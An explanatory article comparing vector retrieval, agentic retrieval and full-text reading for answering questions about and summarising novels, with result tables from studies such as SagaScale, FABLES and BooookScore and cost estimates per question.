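Du and colleagues tested twelve models, some of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for books that fit into each model's context window. It leaves out Qwen3, whose 32,000-token window was too small for any of the novels. The last column gives the share of full-text answers that the grading software could not extract.

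| Model | Window | Vector retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128K | 55.8 | 53.3 | 63.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128K | 57.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 128K | 48.8 | 53.5 | 65.9 | 2.3 |
| o1 | 200K | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| o4-mini | 200K | 57.1 | 64.1 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200K | 53.8 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 200K | 51.4 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 26.2 |
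| Claude Opus 4 | 200K | 51.1 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 200K | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1M | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 1M | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 | |

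On average, full text beat vector retrieval by 10.9 points and agentic retrieval by 4.4. Models with smaller windows answered questions about shorter books, while the million-token models answered questions about the entire set, so the rows aren't directly comparable. With full text, every million-token model except GPT-4.1 mini beat the best agentic score on the entire set, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

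Full text loses its advantage if books that don't fit in the context window count as failures. It then averages 27.7%, against 48.1% for vector retrieval and 55.8% for agentic retrieval. This mostly reflects the context windows available at the time, since 11 of the 16 runs used models limited to 200,000 tokens or less. A window of a million tokens holds every book in the set.

Agentic retrieval still did better than full text in six of the 14 runs in the table, and a formatting problem explains most of these. The instruction to put the final answer between two tags came before the book, and some models no longer followed it by the end of the novel, which left some answers unreadable. If o1's unreadable answers had been right as often as its others, it would have scored about 75% instead of 51.7%. The same correction would put full text ahead of agentic retrieval in every run except o4-mini's.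 The correction is generous, because agentic retrieval may have lost some answers in the same way, but it suggests that some models got more questions right than their scores show, and that instructions belong after the book, next to the question.

Accuracy fell as books got longer with all three methods. The average score across all books was lower than the score for books of up to 128,000 tokens by 6.8 points with vector retrieval, 6.3 with full text and 5.5 with agentic retrieval. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose full-text accuracy stayed about the same at every length.

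### Searching again, and answering too soon

With vector retrieval, the models were either all right or all wrong on two thirds of the questions. The outcome seems to have depended on the three retrieved chunks rather than on the model. With agentic retrieval, this share fell to a quarter, and at least one model solved 72.6% of the questions that none had solved with vector retrieval.

Repeated searching helps less if a model answers too soon. Du and colleagues show why with a simplified calculation. Suppose that after each search, a model gives a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability e, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on searches, its chance of ending with the right answer is

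a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a / (a + e)

A model with an a of 0.5 and an e of 0.1 ends up right 83% of the time. A model with the same a but an e of 0.3 ends up right only 63% of the time, although the two would score the same with a single search.

The formula assumes that each search has an independent chance of success, which is too optimistic for a novel because a question that one search fails to answer will often fail on the next search too. With vector retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50% of the questions correctly and about 11% wrongly, and declined the rest. The formula therefore predicts 82% correct answers for agentic retrieval, far above the actual 60.6%.

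Gemini 2.5 Pro also almost stopped declining to answer once it could search repeatedly, and its wrong answers rose from about 11% of all questions to about 39%. Readers get more right answers with repeated searching, but far fewer warnings that the evidence is missing.

### How far the result carries

Retrieving only three chunks is a weak baseline to compare with full text, and agentic retrieval used the same simple search. Du and colleagues did not test retrieving more chunks, keyword search or reranking, so full text's lead over a well-built retrieval system is probably smaller than 10.9 points.

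The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* notes that leading models are getting much better at using long contexts, which would favour full text. But newer models are also better at planning searches, so the gap at the end of 2026 could be larger or smaller.

The biggest limitation for this topic is that Du and colleagues discarded interpretive material and required short answers, which excluded questions such as how loyalty develops in *Moby-Dick*. Full text should have a larger advantage on such a question, because the evidence is spread across more than three chunks. But models in NoCha did worst on claims that depended on the whole book, even with all of it in the context window, so the full-text answer could still be poor.

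### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions, as Laitenberger, Manning and Liu explain in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025). Peng Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window and retrieval matched a version that read the full text in a window extended to 16,000 tokens. Zhuowan Li and colleagues used stronger models and found that full text won on several tests, at a much higher cost. Tan Yu and colleagues then reported that retrieval beat full text if the chunks stayed in their original order. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) still describes the conclusions of recent studies as contradictory.

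The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both have million-token context windows. On SagaScale, they score two points apart with vector retrieval, but GPT-4.1 leads by more than 22 points with full text. Someone who tested only the mini version would conclude that reading the whole book brings no benefit.

The length of the text matters too. On QuALITY, where texts are about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the full text, higher than with any of the retrieval methods that Laitenberger and colleagues tried. Some studies cut off novels that exceed the context window and still call the result full-text reading. *ComoRAG* (2025), which introduces a retrieval system for novels, gave GPT-4o mini at most 128,000 tokens of books that average over 200,000, so the model's score of 30.6% on multiple-choice questions is not evidence against reading a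 whole book.

The retrieval systems and the questions differ just as much. The systems retrieve anywhere from three chunks, in SagaScale, to several hundred. Questions written from single passages suit a method that finds such passages.

### Longer lists in the order of the book

Vector retrieval works much better when the software retrieves more chunks and passes them on in the order in which they appear in the book, rather than in order of similarity. Laitenberger and colleagues call this DOS RAG, for "document's original structure". They tested it with GPT-4o on 229 multiple-choice questions about 58 texts, averaging 184,000 tokens, from the ∞Bench benchmark.

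With 30,000 tokens of text, or about 300 small chunks, this method answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The same search scored 87.8% when the chunks were sorted by similarity instead of book order. Order matters more as the list grows, because hundreds of shuffled passages are hard to follow. For the question about the cough in *Black Beauty*, a list in book order would show Ginger getting worse, while a list sorted by similarity might put her last cough first.

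Accuracy stopped rising at about 30,000 tokens. RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries, and ReadAgent, which takes notes, both scored lower, although ReadAgent used 86,000 tokens per question. Laitenberger and colleagues' ordinary vector retrieval differed from RAPTOR only in having no summaries, yet it did better. This conflicts with the modest gains that RAPTOR's developers reported and suggests that summaries become less useful once a model can take in many original passages.

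Laitenberger and colleagues did not compare DOS RAG with full text on these long books, because most were too long for GPT-4o. On QuALITY, full text outperformed DOS RAG. They tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for open-ended ones.

### Results in favour of structure

A small, well-chosen part of a text sometimes works as well as the full text. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, Singh and Weems (2026) search short recaps to choose chapters, then search for passages within those chapters and add the text around the best ones. On 179 questions from QuALITY, this method scored 81.0% with at most 1,500 tokens of text. Using the full text scored 79.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, and ordinary vector retrieval scored 70.4%.

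The advantage did not carry over to full-length novels. On 1,526 questions from NovelQA, the chapter method scored 55.7% and ordinary retrieval 56.8%. The chapter method was slightly better at interpreting passages and counting events, but more than eight points worse on questions about settings. Both got only about 30% of the counting questions right, so neither is likely to be reliable for questions such as how many ships the *Pequod* meets. Singh and Weems did not test full text on the novels. They cite an older score of 71.8% for GPT-4 with full novels, but for a different set of books.

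Retrieval has a clearer advantage on long conversation histories, where *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reports higher scores for plain retrieval than for full context. These histories consist largely of separate exchanges, most of them irrelevant to a given question, whereas the chapters of a novel depend on each other.

### Routing, notes and code

Several methods try to combine the low cost of retrieval with the coverage of full text. One is *routing*, as in Self-Route, which Zhuowan Li and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model first receives retrieved chunks and either answers the question or declares it unanswerable. It receives the full text only if it declares the question unanswerable. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes this approach as routing questions by difficulty.

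SagaScale gives a rough idea of how a router would work on novels if it sent questions to the full text only when the model declined to answer from retrieved chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 39% of the questions after seeing three chunks, so only those would need a full reading. The router would also keep the 11% of answers that were wrong. This approach works poorly for whole-document questions because a model can write something plausible from almost any three chunks, so it is unlikely to decline.

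Routing questions by their wording isn't reliable either. LadderRAG's first version labelled 55% of its test questions as local, although every question needed at least two sections of the book.

Agentic systems can keep notes from one search to the next. *ComoRAG* searches three collections: the original chunks, summaries of similar chunks, and summaries of consecutive passages that follow the plot. If the model can't answer after the first search, it writes new queries to find the missing information. It then notes how each result bears on the question, combines these notes with relevant earlier ones and tries again to answer, for up to five rounds.

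In one example, the question is why Mrs MacIntyre, who never writes letters, suddenly buys ink. A single search finds only a vague clue about a cut-up newspaper. Further searches lead to the answer that she had recognised a photograph and meant to write to the newspaper to sell her story.

ComoRAG scored 72.9% with GPT-4o mini on the 229 ∞Bench questions, compared with 65.5% for the best ordinary retrieval method. Removing new queries lowered its score to 55.0%, and removing notes lowered it to 62.0%. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. Using GPT-4.1 in the loop raised the score to 78.2%, still well below DOS RAG's 93.1% with GPT-4o. The two experiments differ in several ways, but ComoRAG may have lost more from its 6,000-token limit on context than it gained from its extra rounds.

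Before receiving a question, ReadAgent has a model divide the whole book into "pages" at natural breaks and write a short gist of each. When a question arrives, the model uses the gists to choose which pages to reread in full, then answers. The gists cover the entire book in order, so this approach suits whole-document questions better than a plain search does. But a gist of chapter 3 of *Moby-Dick* could easily leave out Bulkington, and then nothing would prompt the model to reread the passage about him.

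Newer models can control when they condense what they have read. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared this with software that condenses the history automatically when the context window fills up. With a 32,000-token limit, GPT 6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21% to 56%.

*Recursive language models* keep the book outside the context window, as data in a program. The model writes code that searches, samples or divides the text, and this code can call the model again on any piece. For the loyalty question, the model could have a fresh copy of itself note what each of the 135 chapters of *Moby-Dick* shows about loyalty, and then compare the notes. This amounts to map-reduce summarising in which the model decides how to divide the text.

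Such a program covers the whole book and has the question from the start, which makes it the most promising of these methods for finding themes. It is less suited to finding surprises. For example, the copy that processes chapter 23 can't detect that Bulkington never appears again, so the main model would have to initiate that check.

### The case against very large windows

*You don't need long context* (2026), by Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia, concludes that long contexts are unnecessary for the tasks it tested, but says other tasks may benefit from them. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (November 2026) reported the stronger claim that the researchers consider very large windows a dead end.

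Belcak and colleagues stored each long text as one or more files. An agent searched the files by keyword and read extracts of up to 8,000 characters. When the agent's working history neared a limit, it wrote a recap and restarted from the recap. The researchers compared this *selective reading* with a baseline that they describe as receiving the full input.

| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.5: baseline / selective | GPT 5.6 Sol: baseline / selective |
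|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions on documents, dialogues and code | 68.0 / 67.6 | 70.8 / 72.6 |
| LOONG | Comparing reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 / 79.3 | 79.3 / 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across several documents | 65.0 / 84.0 | 82.0 / 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | Finding an inserted sentence | 60.0 / 100 | 80.0 / 100 |
| RULER | Artificial search and counting tasks | 62.5 / 95.7 | 65.5 / 96.4 |
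| Counting-Stars | Finding scattered numbers | 98.5 / 99.7 | 99.3 / 99.7 |
| BABILong | Combining facts hidden in book text | 67.1 / 92.0 | 70.7 / 94.0 |

None of the tests involves summarising a book, identifying its themes or finding anything surprising in it. LOONG comes closest, because its questions typically depend on several complete documents. The last four tests use artificial facts hidden in long texts, which are close to ideal targets for a keyword search. Six other tests in the paper cover long-running agent work, such as repairing software.

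Some baselines apparently did not include the full text. BABILong has five text lengths, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. If the questions are spread evenly over them, the average text must be at least 250,000 tokens long. But the reported usage for GPT 5.6 Sol averages about 126,000 input tokens per question, even though its context window could hold any of the texts. On LongBench v2, where texts run up to 2 million words, the baseline for the same model used only 18,000 new tokens per question. Usage on AA-LCR matches the length of its documents. On that benchmark, selective reading scored far higher than the baseline with Opus 4.5 but only one point higher with GPT 5.6 Sol.

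The paper makes a good case that a capable agent can answer many specific questions without holding the whole text. That case doesn't extend to finding themes, because a keyword search needs a keyword and a theme may not have one. The recaps have a related problem. Belcak and colleagues found that the best recaps keep the facts needed for the remaining work rather than the gist of everything so far, but in a novel, nobody knows which facts those are until later. For example, the friendship at the inn in *Moby-Dick* seems comic until the oath and the musket change its meaning.

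### What fifty questions cost

GPT 5.6 Sol can process a 250,000-token novel at its standard price. Belcak and colleagues list its rates on September 29, 2026 as $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. If each answer takes 1,000 output tokens, the first full-text question costs $1.02, with $1.00 for the book and $0.02 for the answer. If the provider has kept the processed book in its cache, each later question costs $0.12, because the book then costs only $0.10.

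| Method | One question, no caching | One question, caching | Fifty questions, no caching | Fifty questions, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | $1.02 | $1.02 | $51.00 | $6.90 |
| 30,000 retrieved tokens in book order | $0.14 | $0.14 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Agentic retrieval, eight searches | $0.24 | $0.09 | $12.06 | $4.32 |
| Three retrieved chunks | $0.03 | $0.03 | $1.31 | $1.31 |

These figures exclude the small costs of the questions, search queries and embeddings, and are based on the book staying in the cache throughout. The agentic figures follow SagaScale's design, in which each search adds three new chunks. Caching lowers the agentic cost because the model receives its earlier chunks again at every step. It doesn't lower the cost of the 30,000-token list, because each question brings different chunks. After 45 questions, the full text costs no more than the list.

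Retrieval is clearly cheaper for a single question, but cost is a weak argument against full text for a reader who spends an evening asking about one book. GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model, costs twice as much for new input but the same for cached input. Fifty questions about the book would cost $100 without caching and about $7 with it, not counting the answers.

Providers can offer these discounts because storing a processed text now takes much less memory. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a model in 2022 needed more than 130 terabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 megabytes.

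Selective reading doesn't always save money at list prices. In Belcak and colleagues' tests, it cut the cost of running GPT 5.6 Sol on AA-LCR from $37.60 to $11.60, but raised the cost on LongBench v2 from $79.20 to $90.20. The paper's largest claimed saving, a factor of 233, assumes that providers would charge 70% less per token for the shorter context, a discount that list prices don't include.

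The assumption does have a basis in providers' costs. Belcak and colleagues found that generating text on rented data-centre hardware cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. On a small desktop machine, several models took about twice as long to produce each token with a long context. Agentic retrieval avoids most of that slowdown but has its own delays, because eight searches and an answer require nine consecutive model calls.

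## Summarising a whole book

A request to summarise a book, like a question about themes, gives a search program almost nothing to look for. In *Moby-Dick*, vector retrieval might pick chapter 32, because Ishmael classifies whales there as if they were books, and miss Ahab altogether.

A model therefore has to work through the entire text. It can summarise the parts and merge the results, update a single summary along the way, or read everything in one pass. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) describes all three procedures for a related task, writing profiles of fictional characters.

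Researchers judge whether a summary is *faithful* to the book, *complete*, balanced in its *emphasis*, and *coherent* enough to make sense to someone who hasn't read the book. A summary of *Moby-Dick* could be faithful, complete and coherent but still be unbalanced if it spent half its length on the final chase, which takes up only the last three of 135 chapters.

### Merging summaries upwards

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) used it to summarise whole novels, as a way to study the broader problem of how people can supervise AI on tasks that take too long to check.

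Their method is map-reduce summarising in several rounds. The model summarises pieces of the book, then groups of these summaries, until only one is left. The software also gives the model earlier summaries from the same level as context. Each round makes the text five to ten times shorter. At a factor of ten, *Moby-Dick* would shrink from 280,000 tokens to 28,000, then 2,800, and finally 280.

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, that model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

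Many of the summaries read like a list of events. Others contained mistakes because the model saw a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Such a mistake can pass into every later round of summarising. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any single step.

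Merging also tends to lose themes. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details gradually build up love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final one. Even a detail with a 50% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising would reach the final summary only one time in eight.

Merging still has the advantage that a reader can trace a doubtful statement down through the levels of summaries to the original passage. However, Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify invented claims. They found that giving Llama 3.1 models relevant source passages along with the summaries to be merged consistently worked better than plain merging on legal and narrative texts.

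### One running summary

In the second procedure, the model summarises the first chunk, then revises that summary after each new chunk. When the summary gets too long, the model compresses it. Unlike with merging, the model always has some record of the whole story so far, which should help with flashbacks and changes of narrator. But each revision requires choosing what to add, drop or rearrange, and the model can't recover anything it has dropped.

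*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared running summaries with merged ones on 100 books that were then less than a year old. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways, in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Four experienced proofreaders marked every confusing passage in the summaries and wrote down the question it raised, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Other proofreaders from the group checked these marks and agreed with about 80% of them.

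| Problem | Per 100 sentences, running summary | Per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event with key details missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Unimportant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

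Missing information was the most common problem with both methods. But the proofreaders worked without the books, so they could notice only gaps that made a summary confusing. They would not notice a subplot that had been left out entirely.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same eight problems. Their measure, also called BooookScore, is the share of a summary's sentences that have none of these problems. It measures only coherence, so a coherent summary of the wrong book could get a perfect score.

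Much of the running summary's weakness seems to come from how many times it is updated. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, which makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000. With the larger chunks, Claude 2's running summaries scored 90.9%, up from 78.6% and about the same as merging (90.3%).

Readers wanted detail as well as coherence. When the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged summary's in 11%. They preferred the merged summary's structure in 59% of cases and the running summary's in 35%. Overall, they preferred the merged summary by only 54% to 44%, because some were willing to accept a less coherent summary that had more detail.

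### Most of the book at once

With larger context windows, models can summarise a book without intermediate summaries. *FABLES* (2024) covers both approaches. All five of its models used the merging procedure, but Claude 3 Opus processed up to 180,000 tokens at a time and GPT-4 Turbo up to 100,000. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so these two models often received a whole book at once.

The researchers hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new books. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers checked each claim against the book, gave quotations as evidence, and commented on each summary as a whole. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, and the whole study cost $5,200.

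| Model | Tokens read at a time | Faithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

The two models that read large chunks made fewer mistakes in the order of events. However, GPT-4 Turbo was no more faithful than GPT-4, despite reading more at once. Even Claude 3 Opus made about two claims per summary that the reader did not rate as faithful, although most of these were partly true. Only five of the 130 summaries were fully faithful.

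Most of the false claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. One summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* falsely described a dead writer's mother confronting the narrator for selling her daughter's manuscript. About half of the false claims could be refuted only by inference from the book's text.

Omissions were a bigger problem than false claims for the best model. Between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events, depending on the model. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out an important character in 23% of their summaries.

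Long-context models also gave too much weight to endings. Readers noticed this in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Chang and colleagues had seen something similar when Claude 2 left the entire first generation out of its summary of Janika Oza's multigenerational family novel *A History of Burning*. These summaries covered the ending at the expense of the beginning, though an ending deserves some extra space because it resolves the plot.

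Text after the ending can also cause errors. The researchers had left in the authors' biographies, dedications and other extra pages, and some models mistook names there for characters or invented stories from them. Removing these pages before asking for a summary is an easy precaution.

### Newer models and the human standard

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* measured the completeness of summaries in 2025 with 16 novels, most of them published after January of that year. GPT-4o divided each novel into passages of 4,000 tokens and listed each passage's main idea, supporting points and details. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then received the full novels and wrote summaries in answer to 814 questions about these passages.

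The summaries included 76–95% of the main ideas, 43–64% of the supporting points and only 11–38% of the details. Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain the missing details, because longer summaries didn't include noticeably more of the listed facts. The grader counted only 45–64% of the sentences as faithful, a lower share than in *FABLES*. But it compared each sentence with a single passage, so it may have rejected statements that other parts of the book support.

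*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation of models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The material included 300 excerpts from Chinese web novels, and news, science and legal texts. For each text, three people received five machine summaries and one human summary without knowing which was which. They rated each from 1 to 5 on several qualities and ranked all six.

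Across all the material, the human summary beat each model's summary in 66–90% of comparisons. On a sample of 24 novel excerpts, the human summaries scored 0.40 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.34 higher for faithfulness, but 0.10 lower for coherence. Automatic fact-checkers that used only the source text found support for 84% of the claims in the human summaries of novels and 77–79% of those in the models' summaries. The models' weaknesses were therefore in what they included and whether it was true, and fluency was no longer the main difficulty.

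However, the "human" summaries had machine help. The excerpts come from the dataset in *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), for which models wrote a synopsis of every chapter. People then chose the key events from these and combined them in their own words. When two synopses conflicted, they had a model find the relevant passage and corrected the mistake. The result therefore shows that people who merge machine-written notes can outperform a model working alone. It also applies to runs of chapters totalling about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens rather than whole books.

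Liu and colleagues also collected new summaries from people who were not allowed to use AI. The human lead on the novels grew slightly, to 0.45 for informativeness and 0.38 for faithfulness. The writers had two hours per text, too little to read the longest excerpts in full, so people could probably do better. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may have closed some of the gap.

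### Checking the claims

Checking a summary by hand takes hours, so an automatic check would be useful. *FABLES* tested models on this task with 723 of the claims, 69 of them false, and different kinds of evidence. The F1 score falls when a model misses false claims or rejects true ones.

| Evidence given to the model | Model | F1 for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.7% |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.9% |
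| Quotations chosen by the reader | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.9% |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 58.2% |

Giving the model the whole book worked better than giving it quotations chosen by someone who had read the book, because the model needed the surrounding story to interpret the quotations. But even the best result was too low for the check to be reliable.

*LongNovel* (2026) provides a newer test, with 600 summaries of texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors, which fall into eight kinds, such as a wrong number, a reversed cause or an invented event. Older models made some of the errors when writing summaries, and newer models inserted others into summaries written by people. The paper, which covers models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the test as challenging for current models.

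### When an aspect supplies the query

Retrieval is more likely to work when the reader wants a summary of one *aspect* of a book, such as its romance or its crime plot. The aspect then serves as the search query. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 30 public-domain books, using 14 genres as aspects, including comedy and horror. Summaries were limited to 300 tokens.

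To grade the summaries, they had GPT-4o mini build a graph of the relationships in each book and write questions about the important ones. For each aspect, they kept the five questions whose keywords had the most similar embeddings. A model then tried to answer them using the summary. The table gives the word overlap between these answers and the reference answers.

| Length of book | Merging | Running summary | Vector retrieval |
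|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 words | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.1% |
| 90,000–110,000 words | 22.0% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| Over 200,000 words | 20.5% | 19.9% | 20.6% |

Vector retrieval did worse than merging on short texts but matched it on long ones. It was also less work to reuse, because the software indexes a book once for all 14 aspects, while merging starts again for each. GraphRAG did worst on summaries of single aspects, averaging 14.7%, but best on ordinary summaries of the same kind of book, probably because it writes its reports before anyone names an aspect.

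The test probably favours retrieval, because similar embeddings determine both which passages are retrieved and which questions count. The overlap scores are also low and close together. Miyazato and colleagues acknowledge that the answering model may have used its own knowledge of the books. The experiment shows that retrieval can gather material on a named subject, but not that it can identify what matters in a book.

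### Reading or remembering

A model can summarise a famous novel without being given any of its text. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models do this. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues used that paper's prompts to compare such summaries with ones based on the full text. They chose 25 classics, from *A Doll's House*, with under 30,000 words, to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, with nearly half a million.

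GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every book five times from memory and five times with the text. For the memory summaries, the models received the title and author, with instructions to write a very detailed account of the plot. For the others, they received the full text, with instructions not to use prior knowledge of the book.

A judge then compared each of the five memory summaries with each of the five text summaries, which makes 25 comparisons per book. If r is 1 when the memory summary wins, 0 for a tie and −1 when the text summary wins, the book's score is

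S = r(I₁, E₁) + r(I₁, E₂) + … + r(I₅, E₅)

where I₁ to I₅ are the summaries from memory and E₁ to E₅ the ones from the text. The score runs from −25, when the text wins every time, to 25, when memory does. Both models judged their own summaries and each other's. Fu and colleagues ran everything at two *temperatures*, 0.4 and 0.9, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies.

The text won on average for every combination of writer, judge and temperature. For most books the score was negative, in many cases below −20. Four books were exceptions:

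- ***The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*.** Memory won clearly when Gemini wrote the summaries, with scores from 19 to 25. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the text won, with scores from −3 to −25.
- ***Ulysses*.** Memory won in most pairings of writer and judge, but the scores changed a lot with the temperature.
- ***The Count of Monte Cristo*.** Memory scored above 20 in some pairings.

Fu and colleagues read some of these summaries and mostly agreed with the judges. They noted that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although the model had not run out of space. Gemini tended to summarise texts chapter by chapter, which may have caused problems with a poem of 100 cantos. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they suggest that a model working from memory avoids the difficulty of using information in the middle of a very long text. That can't explain the result for *Hamlet*,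 which is only about 30,000 words long. GPT-4.1 did better with the text of both Dante and Shakespeare, so the problem with these two seems to lie with Gemini rather than with the works.

The study's main limitation is that the judge chose the more complete summary, the one with plot information missing from the other, without checking accuracy. It did not receive the book, so an invented duel in *The Count of Monte Cristo* would have counted as extra information. A summary written from memory could also win by including events from a film version, even though its prompt ruled out adaptations. To find out whether summaries written from memory are ever better than those written from the text, someone would have to check their claims against the book, as readers did for *FABLES*.

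The comparison may also have favoured memory because the judge's prompt put the memory summary first, and LLM judges often prefer the first answer. The 25 comparisons for a book are weaker evidence than 25 independent ones, since they reuse the same ten summaries. If a model's five text summaries all stop halfway through the plot, memory can win all 25 comparisons because of that one weakness.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate reading from remembering. An instruction can't remove what a model already knows about *Hamlet*, so the summaries based on the text could draw on memory too. The study does show that the text usually adds something, even for the most famous books. It should add far more for a book the model doesn't know.

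### Books the model has not met

Famous books are a poor test of summarising for this reason, and BookSum, the standard collection, consists of them. It pairs public-domain classics with summaries from study-guide websites such as CliffsNotes. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of several of these summaries, it could complete them. A model may therefore score well on BookSum by remembering someone else's summary. *BookAsSumQA* takes its books from BookSum, and *LongNovel* takes its English chapters from it.

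New books reduce the problem, but a model's training data can still include their plots, through reviews and fan pages. Chang and colleagues therefore searched for summaries of their 100 books and found only spoiler-free reviews. Wei and colleagues had a model summarise random chapters from 103 Chinese novels and removed the 27 it seemed to recognise. As with NoCha, such precautions work only for a while. The books in *FABLES* date from 2023 and 2024, so they are no longer new to the models of late 2026.

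An unpublished manuscript is safer still, as long as nobody has put it online, and its author can easily spot a missing subplot or a false motive. But few other people have read it, so a larger study would have to pay people to read each book first. Before using a published book, a researcher can ask the model to summarise it without providing the text. If the model gets the plot right, the book is unsuitable for the test.

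## Finding themes and recurring motifs

A plot summary of *Moby-Dick* can mention the friendship at the inn, the oath and Starbuck's musket without connecting them. To find the theme of loyalty, a reader has to connect them, which takes five steps. They *notice* scenes that bear on loyalty, even if the scenes share no words. They *group* these scenes and leave out those that belong to another theme, such as courage. They *name* the group precisely enough that the name wouldn't fit every sea story. They *weigh* how much the theme matters in the whole book. Finally, they *cite* passages from different parts of the book so that someone else can check the claim.

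Vector retrieval and full-text reading can both fail at every step, usually in different ways.

| Step | Vector retrieval | Full-text reading |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The search misses scenes that don't resemble the query | The model has every scene but may give some of them almost no weight |
| Group | The model can group only the few chunks it receives | The work grows with the number of themes as well as the length of the book |
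| Name | A name based on three chunks may describe a single episode | The model may choose a label that fits any book, or one it remembers from critics |
| Weigh | The list of chunks is equally long whether a theme occurs five times or fifty | The model has to keep a tally across the book and often loses it |
| Cite | The passages are genuine but may all come from one chapter | The model can cite any chapter but may misquote or pick the wrong scene |

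### Scenes with no words in common

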